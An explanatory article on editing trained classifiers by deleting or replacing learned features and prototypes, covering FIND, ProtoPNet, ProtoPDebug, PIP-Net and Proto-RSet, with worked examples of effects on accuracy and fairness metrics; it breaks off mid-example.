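# Human-in-the-loop refinement of neural networks by deleting or replacing learned components, and its effects on accuracy and fairness

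## What does it mean to delete or replace part of a trained network?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels that people have given to a set of examples. A classifier is a network that chooses among fixed classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion. When a trained classifier has a fault, the usual remedy is to gather better data and train again. In human-in-the-loop refinement, a person instead examines the parts that the network has learned, judges which of them respond to the wrong things, and deletes or replaces those parts, with little or no new data.

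Editing part of a trained network is appealing mostly because it costs less than retraining. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that retraining is expensive and can introduce new faults. They rank targeted edits among the most useful things that research into the inner workings of networks could deliver, but call them "not yet fully practical".

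### Features, and the layer that weighs them

Most classifiers divide into two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all of the layers, turns an input (a photograph, a paragraph of text) into a list of numbers, the feature vector f. The final layer then computes a score for each class: it multiplies every number in f by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, a method for editing text classifiers, write the whole step as

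p = softmax(Wf + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per feature, b holds the constants, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The final layer is easier to interpret than the extractor, where a feature may depend on millions of weights in ways nobody can follow by eye. Column i of W contains all the weights that connect feature i to the classes, so a person who can work out what feature i responds to can also see which classes the network uses it for and object to that use.

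Here, a component is any learned part of a network that a person can inspect and edit on its own. The simplest is a unit, which is one neuron or one dimension of a layer's output, such as a single entry of f. A prototype is a stored vector, usually tied to a training example or a patch of a training image. The network compares new inputs with it, and a close match counts as evidence for the prototype's class. A concept is a component that has a human-readable name and that the network uses to make its prediction. For example, in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) rebuilt image classifiers so that the final layer received only scores for named concepts such as "dog", "snow" and "stripes". A sparse feature is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers its layers pass on) that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has found. It is active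 on few inputs, and people can often describe it in words.

Some of these components are much easier to interpret than others. Every network has units, but a single unit may respond to several unrelated patterns. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues concede that such a unit is difficult to delete when some of its patterns are useful and others harmful. Concepts have names from the start, but someone has to supply the list of concepts.

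### Deletion, worked by hand

To delete feature i, an editor sets column i of W to zero. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do this with a mask Q, a table of the same shape as W that starts out full of ones:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting column i of Q to zero disconnects feature i from every class. The extractor still computes the feature, but no later part of the network uses it.

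A small example shows what this does to predictions. *FIND* includes an experiment with real biographies, in which the classifier has to tell nurses from surgeons. The sexes are unevenly spread over the two occupations, so classifiers tend to use gender as evidence, and they often get female surgeons and male nurses wrong. Suppose that such a classifier has only two features, one for words about hospital wards and one for female pronouns, and that its score is

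2 × (ward words) + 1.5 × (female pronouns) − 2

A positive score means "nurse" and a negative one "surgeon". With two classes, one score is enough, computed from the difference between the two rows of W. The table shows how two edits affect the scores of four biographies.

| Biography | Ward words | Female pronouns | Original score | Pronoun feature deleted | Deleted, constant refitted to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
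| Female nurse | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1, right | −0.4, wrong | 0.6, right |
| Male nurse | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4, wrong | −0.4, wrong | 0.6, right |
| Female surgeon | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1, wrong | −1.4, right | −0.4, right |
| Male surgeon | 0.3 | 0 | −1.4, right | −1.4, right | −0.4, right |

With the pronoun feature deleted, the classifier labels the female surgeon correctly but now mislabels the female nurse, so it still makes two errors. The edit was sensible, and the ward words do separate the two occupations, but the constant of −2 was set for a model in which pronouns added 0.75 to the average score. Without that contribution, every score is too low, and the classifier labels every example "surgeon".

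There are two ways to repair this. One is to set the deleted feature to its average value instead of zero. Its average over the four biographies is 0.5, which adds 0.75 to every score and makes all four predictions correct with no further change. The other is refitting, which means retraining the final layer, or more of the network, after the edit. In this example, changing the constant to −1 is enough, and any value between −1.6 and −0.6 would also work.

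Replacement puts a different component, chosen by a person or by training, in place of the deleted one. It usually requires refitting too. Suppose the editor replaces the pronoun feature with a count of surgical terms. Without refitting, the new feature keeps the old weight of +1.5 towards "nurse", which had some statistical basis for pronouns but has none for surgical terms.

### What refitting does by itself

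Refitting can change a model's behaviour even when nobody has deleted anything, which makes any experiment on edits harder to interpret. Work on "last-layer retraining", for example, keeps the feature extractor but replaces the final layer with a newly trained one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that the new layer does significantly better when trained on held-out data that the network has not seen than when trained on the original training data.

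Last-layer retraining seems to help because the held-out data has a better balance of groups than the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought no improvement over the original model when the held-out set had the same imbalance as the training set, but greatly raised accuracy on the worst-served groups when the balance was better. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis about the geometry of features during training. In the toy example, refitting both weights on equal numbers of all four kinds of biography would push the pronoun weight towards zero without any deletion, since pronouns carry no information about occupation in such data.

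An experiment that deletes components and then refits on better-balanced data needs a comparison model that was only refitted, so that the effect of deletion can be separated from the effect of refitting. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues largely avoid this problem by refitting on the original training data with the mask fixed. The fixed mask also stops the refit from restoring the deleted weights.

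Refitting does not make deletion unnecessary. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied refitting on medical data and found that it can raise accuracy for the worst-performing group while leaving the model susceptible to the same misleading patterns.

### Confounds

The pronoun feature is a confound, a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Researchers also call it a "shortcut", a "spurious correlation" or "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a running example that is common in this field, a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear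 in front of water in the training data, so the classifier can score well on that data by using the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed by a lake.

That confound exists in the world, but others come from how people collect data. For example, if every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the label only in that collection. Medical classifiers have learned hospital identifiers in the same way. Training does not prevent this, because it provides images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. A confound is also often easier to learn, or less noisy, than the valid evidence.

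We also can't tell from the data which pattern is the confound, because that depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat, the network should use the background and ignore the bird. The argument for having a person in the loop is that somebody has to decide which patterns are valid reasons for a prediction.

The term "confounder" can mislead here, because in causal inference it means a common cause of two other things. By that definition, the confounder in the waterbird data is the kind of bird, which determines both the label and where the bird lives, and is what an editor would most want to keep.

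### Measuring the effect of an edit

The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A confound helps accuracy on ordinary test data, which come from the same distribution as the training data, but hurts it on shifted data, which come from a different distribution. Suppose half of the biographies belong to nurses and half to surgeons, 90% of the nurses are women, 90% of the surgeons are men, and everyone resembles the matching entry in the table above. The original classifier then has an accuracy of 0.90. Its accuracy falls to 0.50 on shifted data with equal numbers of men and women in both occupations.

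Worst-group accuracy measures this kind of failure directly. Hill and colleagues form groups by combining each label with each value of the confound (female nurses, male nurses, and so on), compute the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest. They note that a model with high average accuracy may still do no better than guessing on the smallest groups.

FPED and FNED, the false positive and false negative equality differences, compare kinds of error instead. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, devised them for a detector of toxic comments that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data and in only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had overgeneralised. A false positive is a harmless comment that the model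 flags as toxic; the false positive rate is the share of all harmless comments that it flags. FPED adds up the gaps between each group's rate and the overall rate:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR of group g|, over all groups g

FNED does the same for false negatives, the toxic comments that the model fails to flag. Both measures are still in use, and *C2PO* (2025) applies them to bias in large language models.

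If "nurse" is the positive answer and a classifier labels 20% of 400 female surgeons and 5% of 600 male surgeons as nurses, it makes 80 + 30 = 110 false positives among 1,000 people, an overall rate of 0.11. FPED is |0.11 − 0.20| + |0.11 − 0.05| = 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. With two groups, FPED always equals the difference between their rates. The sum includes one difference per group, so an FPED over dozens of identity terms is not comparable with one over two sexes. FPED also depends on the score threshold at which the model switches from one answer to the other, and Dixon and colleagues had to choose a threshold for each of their models.

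A bigger weakness is that both measures ignore accuracy. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) points out that a model which gives every input the same answer scores a perfect 0 on both and is useless. The toy classifier turns into exactly such a model halfway through its repair:

| Measure | Original | Pronoun feature deleted | Deleted and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary data | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
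| Accuracy, shifted data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| FPED | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FNED | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the bottom two rows would conclude that the deletion had worked and stop there. Real cases are less extreme, but a drop in FPED or FNED means little unless we also know how accuracy changed.

### From editing words to editing components

If the toy classifier labels a female surgeon a nurse, a person can overrule it, but the next biography like hers will get the same score of 0.1 and the same wrong answer. Deleting the pronoun feature changes how the classifier makes every later prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish in this way between an intervention, which changes the model's behaviour on a single input, and a global edit, which changes the model itself. A global edit is useful because it applies to every later input,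 but this also makes a mistaken deletion more dangerous.

The idea predates its use on deep networks. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, contrasted overriding a system's outcomes with "rewiring" its reasoning. They gave 13 students printouts showing how simple classifiers had sorted emails into folders, and asked them to suggest improvements. Of the 331 suggestions, 53% were to add or remove words the classifier used as features, and another 12% were to change a word's weight.

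Whether the participants' edits helped depended on how the researchers built them into the model. In one method, they turned the edits into constraints on a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. They removed the words a participant had rejected and required the words a participant had favoured to carry positive weight. On average, this did about 3 to 5% worse than a version that used only the participants' corrected folder labels. Some edits repeated what the classifier had already learned, others touched too few words to matter, and some forced the remaining weights to poor values. A less strict method treated each participant's chosen words as a second classifier that helped to train the first. With feedback on keywords, it beat the labels-only version for 11 of the 13 participants.

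Later systems made such feedback faster and tested it on more people. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) built a tool that prompts users to label single words as well as whole documents and retrains quickly enough for live use. In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) collected word labels from 43 people with no background in machine learning and found that their algorithm was robust even to poor labels.

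*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) probably has the most careful comparison of editing a model with labelling more data. The researchers gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that separated messages about hockey from messages about baseball. One group could only label messages. The other could also add, remove and reweight words, and on average removed 7.4 of the system's 10 original words. The editors' classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) of 0.85, against 0.77 for the labellers'. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers offline with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, the labellers' scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The labellers had labelled 182 messages each on average, and the editors 47, so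 editing was the more efficient use of a person's effort, though the larger set of labels eventually produced the better classifier. The researchers also expected users to make the model worse at times, so they included an unlimited undo button.

In these systems the features were mostly words, so users could see what they were deleting. The units in a deep network's final layer are only numbered, so the editor first needs an explanation of each one, such as the phrases that activate it most strongly. That explanation can misrepresent the unit, a risk that doesn't arise when the feature is a word such as "hockey". Larger networks also have more units to inspect. The text classifiers in *FIND* had 30 units before the final layer, whereas BERT-base, a widely used language model of the same period, has 768. Having more units leaves more room for over-editing, in which each deletion looks justified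 but the model still ends up worse.

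## How does a person remove a bad prototype from an image classifier, and what does it cost in accuracy?

One way to avoid unlabelled units is to build the network so that every component comes with a picture. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents such a network, the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph by comparing small regions of it with stored examples of parts, such as the head of a sparrow. An editor can look at those examples and reject the ones that show something irrelevant.

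### How ProtoPNet reaches a prediction

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph was cropped around the bird and labelled only with its species. ProtoPNet makes a prediction in four steps.

The convolutional layers, taken from a standard image classifier, turn a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a patch embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers that roughly describes one region of the photograph.

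The network then compares each of the 49 patch embeddings with each prototype, a stored vector of the same length. If d² is the squared distance between the two vectors, their similarity is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity is large when the vectors nearly coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart.

The network then applies max-pooling, which keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. This value measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the image. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

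The final layer then turns these similarities into a score for each species. Every species has ten prototypes, 2,000 in all. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards every other. If the network had only the two head prototypes and kept these weights, the clay-coloured sparrow would score 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

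Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first stage adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes while the final layer stays fixed. It minimises a loss made up of the classification error and two other terms. The cluster cost is low when every training image has some patch close to a prototype of its own class, and the separation cost is low when its patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training images of its class. Each prototype is then exactly the embedding of a real patch, so the network can display that patch as the prototype's picture. The third stage refits the final layer.

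### How a confound becomes a prototype

The cluster and separation costs do not require a prototype to show part of a bird. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every photograph of a crested auklet contains a blue square. A prototype that matches the square is close to some patch in every auklet image and far from every patch in the other images, so it does better on both costs than a prototype of the beak could. In ordinary photographs, patches of sky, sea or branches can have the same effect if they tend to appear with a particular species.

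The editor sees the training photograph with a box around the prototype's patch, usually next to other images that match the prototype well. If the box contains only sky, the editor has probably found a confound. A heat map, made by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, shows where each match lies. For any prediction, the editor can also see the prototype's contribution, which is its weight times its similarity.

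Such prototypes are common. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet on the same 200 species several times and found between 157 and 251 prototypes per run, 206 on average, whose patch did not touch the bird at all. These prototypes were less likely than the others to have large final-layer weights, but many still had substantial ones. The count is lenient because it excludes any patch that overlapped the bird even slightly. Only 1,077 of the 2,000 prototypes overlapped it by 75% or more.

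### Masking, refitting and retraining

The simplest way to remove a prototype is to mask it by setting its final-layer weights to zero, with or without then refitting the final layer. A more thorough method retrains the prototypes themselves and penalizes any that resemble a rejected one.

Gerstenberger and colleagues compared all three. To make the experiment repeatable, they simulated the user with a program that rejected every prototype whose patch lay wholly outside the bird's outline. Human annotators had already drawn the outlines for this data set. The table gives the average accuracies.

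| Edit | Accuracy before refitting the final layer | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.778 |
| Masking | 0.770 | 0.776 |
| Retraining with a penalty, first round | 0.732 | 0.745 |
| Retraining with a penalty, fifth round | 0.739 | 0.749 |

Masking removed about a tenth of the prototypes and cost 0.8 percentage points, most of which came back with refitting. The remaining difference was not statistically significant over ten repetitions. (Their conclusion puts the cost of masking at 1.4%, which does not match these averages.)

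Retraining lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, a larger drop than masking caused, but it also changed the prototypes more. The added penalty pushes all prototypes away from the rejected ones, which Gerstenberger and colleagues call antitypes. After the first round, between 38 and 77 prototypes again lay outside the bird, though none were on the same patch as before. By the fifth round, after about 350 clicks in total, almost none lay outside it, and the number that overlapped the bird by at least 75% had risen from 1,077 to 1,583. Masking can't increase that number because it leaves the borderline prototypes where they are.

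It is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy reflects a worse classifier. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so prototypes of the background still help the model classify them correctly. Gerstenberger and colleagues attribute the drop to information from the background that the retrained model can no longer use. They did not test on data that differs from the training collection, where the retrained model might well have been more accurate than the original.

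### Pruning without a person

Chen and colleagues proposed an automatic pruning step to remove background prototypes without human help. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) tested it in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. On birds, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. On car models, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.8%. Both drops are about as large as the variation between training runs. On NICO, a set of animal photographs that Schlinge and colleagues split so that training and test backgrounds differed, accuracy barely changed, going from 90.0% to 90.2%.

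Pruning was meant to remove background prototypes, but Schlinge and colleagues conclude that it did not do so effectively. The pruned bird model's prototypes overlapped the background about as much as the original model's.

This is probably because the rule targets prototypes without a clear link to one class. It would remove a patch of sky that appears behind forty species but keep a blue square that appears only with auklets, even though the square is more dangerous and a person would reject both.

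### When masking is not enough

In Gerstenberger and colleagues' study, masking bad prototypes lowered accuracy only slightly, partly because each species had ten prototypes and about one in ten was bad. Bontempelli and colleagues studied a harder case, with two prototypes per class and some classes that could be identified perfectly from coloured squares in the images.

In one of their networks, both prototypes of a class matched the same square, so masking them would have left no evidence for the class. They then added a loss term that pushes the prototypes of a class apart, but one prototype still matched the square and the other matched something neither interpretable nor useful. The square alone is enough for near-perfect training accuracy, so training does little to make the network learn about the bird, and a refitted final layer has no good features to use. Proto-RSet, a later system,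 addresses this by checking whether an accurate model exists without the rejected prototype.

An editor could instead delete the prototype and retrain the remaining ones, but one of them may then move onto the square. This return of a deleted confound during later training is called relapse. Deleting the prototype doesn't change the training data, so relying on the square is still the easiest way to reduce the loss.

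### ProtoPDebug

Bontempelli and colleagues built ProtoPDebug to prevent relapse by recording what the user rejects and using that record in the training loss. In each round, the user looks at every prototype and the five or ten training images that match it best. If a match looks confounded, the program adds the embedding of the matching region to a set of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all classes. Snow, for example, might be a fair clue for the class "winter" but not for "wolf". If a match looks especially good, its embedding goes into a set of valid patches. The program then retrains the network and shows the user the new prototypes, and the process repeats until the user finds no more confounds.

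Two terms carry this feedback into training. Write act(p, q) for the similarity between a prototype p and a patch q, by the formula given earlier, and K for the number of classes. The forgetting loss is

L_forget = (1/K) Σ max act(p, f), summed over the classes

where the maximum runs over all pairs of a prototype p of the class and a forbidden patch f for that class. The remembering loss is

L_remember = −(1/K) Σ min act(p, g), summed over the classes

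where the minimum runs over all pairs of a prototype p of the class and a valid patch g. Training minimises

L = L_ProtoPNet + λ_f L_forget + λ_r L_remember

in which λ_f and λ_r set the strength of the two terms.

Because the forgetting loss takes a maximum, at any moment it acts only on the prototype in each class that is most similar to a forbidden patch. Bontempelli and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸, which gives a prototype lying exactly on a forbidden patch a similarity of 18.4. The similarity falls to 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1, so the loss pushes a prototype hard when it is close to a forbidden patch and hardly at all when it is farther away. The loss doesn't control where the prototype goes next. The prototype may land on another confound, which is why the procedure needs several rounds. The forbidden set only grows, so earlier confounds are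 still penalized in later rounds. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that iProto-TREX, a text classifier whose users can swap prototypes, has no such term and is therefore prone to relearning confounds.

They switched off projection in all experiments because it tended to drag prototypes towards the confounds, which would have put the unedited ProtoPNet at an unfair disadvantage. Without projection, a prototype is no longer identical to any training patch, so the user has to infer its meaning from the nearest patches.

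### Tests on birds

In the first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues pasted a coloured square at a random position in the training images of three out of five bird species, using a different colour for each species. The test images had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did badly on the test images. With one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean images.

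The comparison method, IAIA-BL, relies on a person marking the relevant pixels in each annotated image. With three annotated images it was no better than the unedited network, and even with every training image annotated it was worse than the clean network. In ProtoPDebug, rejecting a patch applies to all images at once, which probably explains most of its advantage over IAIA-BL. However, the test conditions favored ProtoPDebug, because the researchers had added the confounds themselves and supplied the feedback before training began. Even so, ProtoPDebug sometimes picked up the water behind the birds, which was not on the forbidden list.

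The second test used natural backgrounds and human participants. To find the species where the background misled ProtoPNet most, Bontempelli and colleagues pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and measured how much performance fell. They trained on the 20 most affected species and debugged the five worst of those. In each round, ten new participants, recruited online and without special knowledge, judged whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. A patch counted as a confound if at least 80% of participants called it background. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time.

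In the first round, they flagged 19 of 97 patches. Retraining mostly kept the flagged confounds from returning, but the sea now appeared as a prototype for the black-footed albatross. They flagged 6 of 74 patches in the second round and 3 of 78 in the third. Every prototype passed in the third round because its best-matching image showed a bird.

F1 rose for all five species in the published results. A preprint of the same work by Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) reported gains in only four, and some citations may still give that figure. The table shows both versions.

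| Species | F1, unedited | F1, debugged (preprint) | F1, debugged (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Debugging helps on average in both versions, but the gains for individual species differ a good deal. The flycatcher shows almost no gain in one version and a gain of 0.26 in the other. The test set contains only 569 images, or about 28 per species, so a handful of photographs can move a species' score by a tenth. The average improvement seems real, but the figures for single species are not very reliable.

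The gain in this experiment is compatible with the loss that Gerstenberger and colleagues found. Bontempelli and colleagues chose the species most affected by their backgrounds, and their test images appear to be the ones with swapped backgrounds, so a prototype of the sea lowered accuracy. Gerstenberger and colleagues used all 200 species with their natural backgrounds, where such a prototype often helps.

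### Tests on chest X-rays

ProtoPDebug's third test was detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that classifiers for this task relied on marks left by the imaging process and on annotations in the picture. Bontempelli and colleagues trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images and tested on 597 positive and 1,147 negative images from other collections, so the test data again differed in distribution from the training data. Lab members, not radiologists, gave the feedback, and they rejected only obvious errors, such as patches outside the body or on an elbow. Over four rounds of prototypes, test F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

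The F1 score doubled, but from a very low base. A program that labelled every test image positive would score 0.51 on the positive class. If the figures are averages over the two classes, as in the test with coloured squares, that program would score 0.26 and coin tosses about 0.49. The unedited network also scored 0.26, and Bontempelli and colleagues describe it as overpredicting COVID. Under either interpretation of the figures, the unedited network was useless and the debugged one was still poor. The researchers suggest that a medical expert could improve the debugged network further by indicating which parts of the lungs matter.

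The X-ray test also shows why the method needs the remembering loss, which Bontempelli and colleagues had left out of the bird tests as unnecessary. When they repeated the last two rounds of the X-ray test without it, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. The user's rejections were reasonable in both versions, but without a record of which prototypes to keep, retraining also damaged useful ones.

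### Radiologists as editors

Most medical work on deleting prototypes uses a different design called PIP-Net, which stores no prototype vectors. As Schlinge and colleagues describe it, each number in a patch embedding counts as a prototype, so the prototypes are units that training has tied to parts of images. Training makes two altered versions of each image and rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both. The final layer has no negative weights, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class, and deleting it cannot raise any class's score.

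*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) used PIP-Net to classify images of bone fractures and skin cancer. The prototypes revealed problems in the data, such as text printed on X-rays, and the paper was the first to show that people can correct PIP-Net by directly disabling unwanted prototypes.

In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) measured how removing bad prototypes affects accuracy. They extended PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans and trained five models to distinguish 243 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 307 scans of people without it. Each trained model had only 4 to 11 prototypes, for a total of 35. Two radiologists rated every prototype on a six-point scale, judging, among other things, whether it lay in a region that Alzheimer's typically affects and whether it showed the right kind of pattern, abnormal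 for the disease class and normal for the other.

About 70% of the prototypes lay in a plausible region and 90% showed a plausible pattern. One of the exceptions counted as evidence for a healthy brain, yet both radiologists saw enlarged ventricles in it, a possible sign of Alzheimer's. Two others counted as evidence for the disease but showed little or nothing abnormal. De Santi and colleagues say such prototypes might reflect a real pattern that radiologists don't yet know, in which case deleting them would be a mistake.

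Deleting the prototypes with implausible patterns left balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, at 82%. Sensitivity, the share of Alzheimer's scans that the model detects, fell from 76% to 74%, and none of the differences was significant.

That result is encouraging but weak. The ratings imply that only about four of the 35 prototypes were deleted, and one of the five models lost none. Each model's test set had about 49 Alzheimer's scans, so a change of two percentage points in sensitivity is about one patient per model, and the experiment could not have detected a modest harm. Prototypes in implausible regions stayed in the models unless their pattern was also wrong. De Santi and colleagues leave performance on patients of different ages to later work.

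Editing also requires a network with usable prototypes, which PIP-Net does not always learn. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) trained PIP-Net to recognise 14 labels in chest X-rays and got meaningful predictions for only two, "No Finding" and "Support Devices". Scores for the other twelve collapsed to zero. The cause may be the training set-up as much as PIP-Net itself, but deleting prototypes would not have fixed those labels.

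### Does the picture show what the prototype responds to?

A prototype's picture may mislead the editor, though everything so far assumes that the picture is a reliable guide. The heat map comes from enlarging a 7 by 7 grid, as if each cell described only the square of pixels beneath it, but the convolutional layers mix information from a much wider area into every cell. A box around a bird's neck may therefore belong to a prototype that depends on the beak or on the water next to the bird.

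*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a ProtoPNet prototype for the red-breasted merganser, a duck, that appeared to show the back of the head. A second method, which traces the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels, highlighted the beak instead. Another prototype showed the neck of a rusty blackbird, but its best matches in test images included necks, beaks and eyes.

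Fifteen people also judged prototypes of everyday classes such as "snowmobile" and "toaster". Given a class's prototypes and ten classes to choose from, they named the right class 98% of the time. But all participants agreed on the usefulness of only 27% of the prototypes. Both results can hold because one good picture of a snowmobile is enough to guess the class, while an editor has to judge every prototype separately.

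Small changes to an image can also change which prototypes match it. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of its three nearest prototypes became a patch of background from a different species. Schlinge and colleagues tested slight changes in brightness and colour, noise, blur and compression, and found that PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable. From this and their other measurements, they concluded that ProtoPNet mostly encodes general shape and colour, not distinct parts. An editor who approves a picture of a wing may therefore be keeping a prototype that detects brown, striped areas and could match tree bark just as well. On birds, however, PIP-Net's prototypes overlapped the background more than ProtoPNet's did.

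These doubts weaken some of the evidence for prototype editing more than the rest. Gerstenberger and colleagues located each prototype by enlarging the grid, so any error in the pictures also affects their reported rise from 1,077 to 1,583 well-placed prototypes. The 96% agreement among the online participants shows that people see the same thing in a picture, but the picture may still be wrong. F1 on test images without the confound does not depend on the pictures, so the results with coloured squares and swapped backgrounds are better evidence that deleting a prototype removed the network's reliance on what the prototype seemed to show.

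## Can a system tell the user which deletions the model can bear?

Even an accurate picture of a prototype does not show how much the network depends on it. An editor who masks a prototype learns that only by measuring accuracy afterwards. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, a system that first estimates how much accuracy would be lost. It gives the user an adjusted network within seconds if the network can stay accurate without the prototype, and a warning otherwise.

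### A set of equally good final layers

The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the observation that many models often fit the same data about equally well. (In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.) A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose training loss is below a chosen limit. Donnelly and colleagues usually set the limit at 1.1 times the lowest loss they could reach.

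Nobody can compute this set for a whole neural network, so Proto-RSet keeps the convolutional layers (the "backbone") and the prototypes fixed and varies only the final layer. This reduces the problem to logistic regression with the prototype similarities as inputs, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Proto-RSet also lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves one weight per prototype. A network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes then has 2,000 final-layer weights instead of 400,000.

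Write w for the list of these weights, L(w) for the training loss, w* for the weights with the lowest loss and θ for the limit. Near w*, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entries describe how sharply the loss curves upwards when one weight changes, and the other entries describe how changes in two weights interact. The formula has no first-order term because the loss is flat at its lowest point. The final layers that meet the limit are those with

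½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L(w*)

and they fill an ellipsoid centred on w*. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the weights can change with little effect on the loss, and narrow in directions where they can't.

Deleting prototype j means requiring w_j = 0. The final layers that satisfy this requirement form a plane, and those that also meet the limit lie where the plane intersects the ellipsoid. This intersection is itself an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the user can delete further prototypes in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no final layer meets both conditions, and Proto-RSet does not allow the deletion.

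### What a deletion costs

The plane meets the ellipsoid if the smallest possible rise in loss with w_j at zero is within the allowed increase. In 1992, Hassibi and Stork derived a formula for this minimum in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* as a way to shrink networks, and *Thanos* (2025) uses the same formula to prune large language models.

Let δ be the change in all the weights. The task is to minimise ½ δᵀHδ subject to δ_j = −w_j, where w_j is now the weight's value at the optimum. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies

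Hδ + λe_j = 0, so δ = −λH⁻¹e_j

where e_j is a list of zeros with a 1 in position j. The constraint then gives λ = w_j / [H⁻¹]_jj, where [H⁻¹]_jj is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. Putting this back into the two expressions gives the change in the weights and the rise in loss:

δ = −(w_j / [H⁻¹]_jj) H⁻¹e_j

cost = w_j² / (2[H⁻¹]_jj)

The first formula sets w_j to zero and shifts the other weights to compensate as much as possible for the loss of prototype j.

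Suppose a class has two prototypes, the best weights are (1, 1), the allowed increase in loss is 0.5, and

H = [[2, 1.6], [1.6, 2]]

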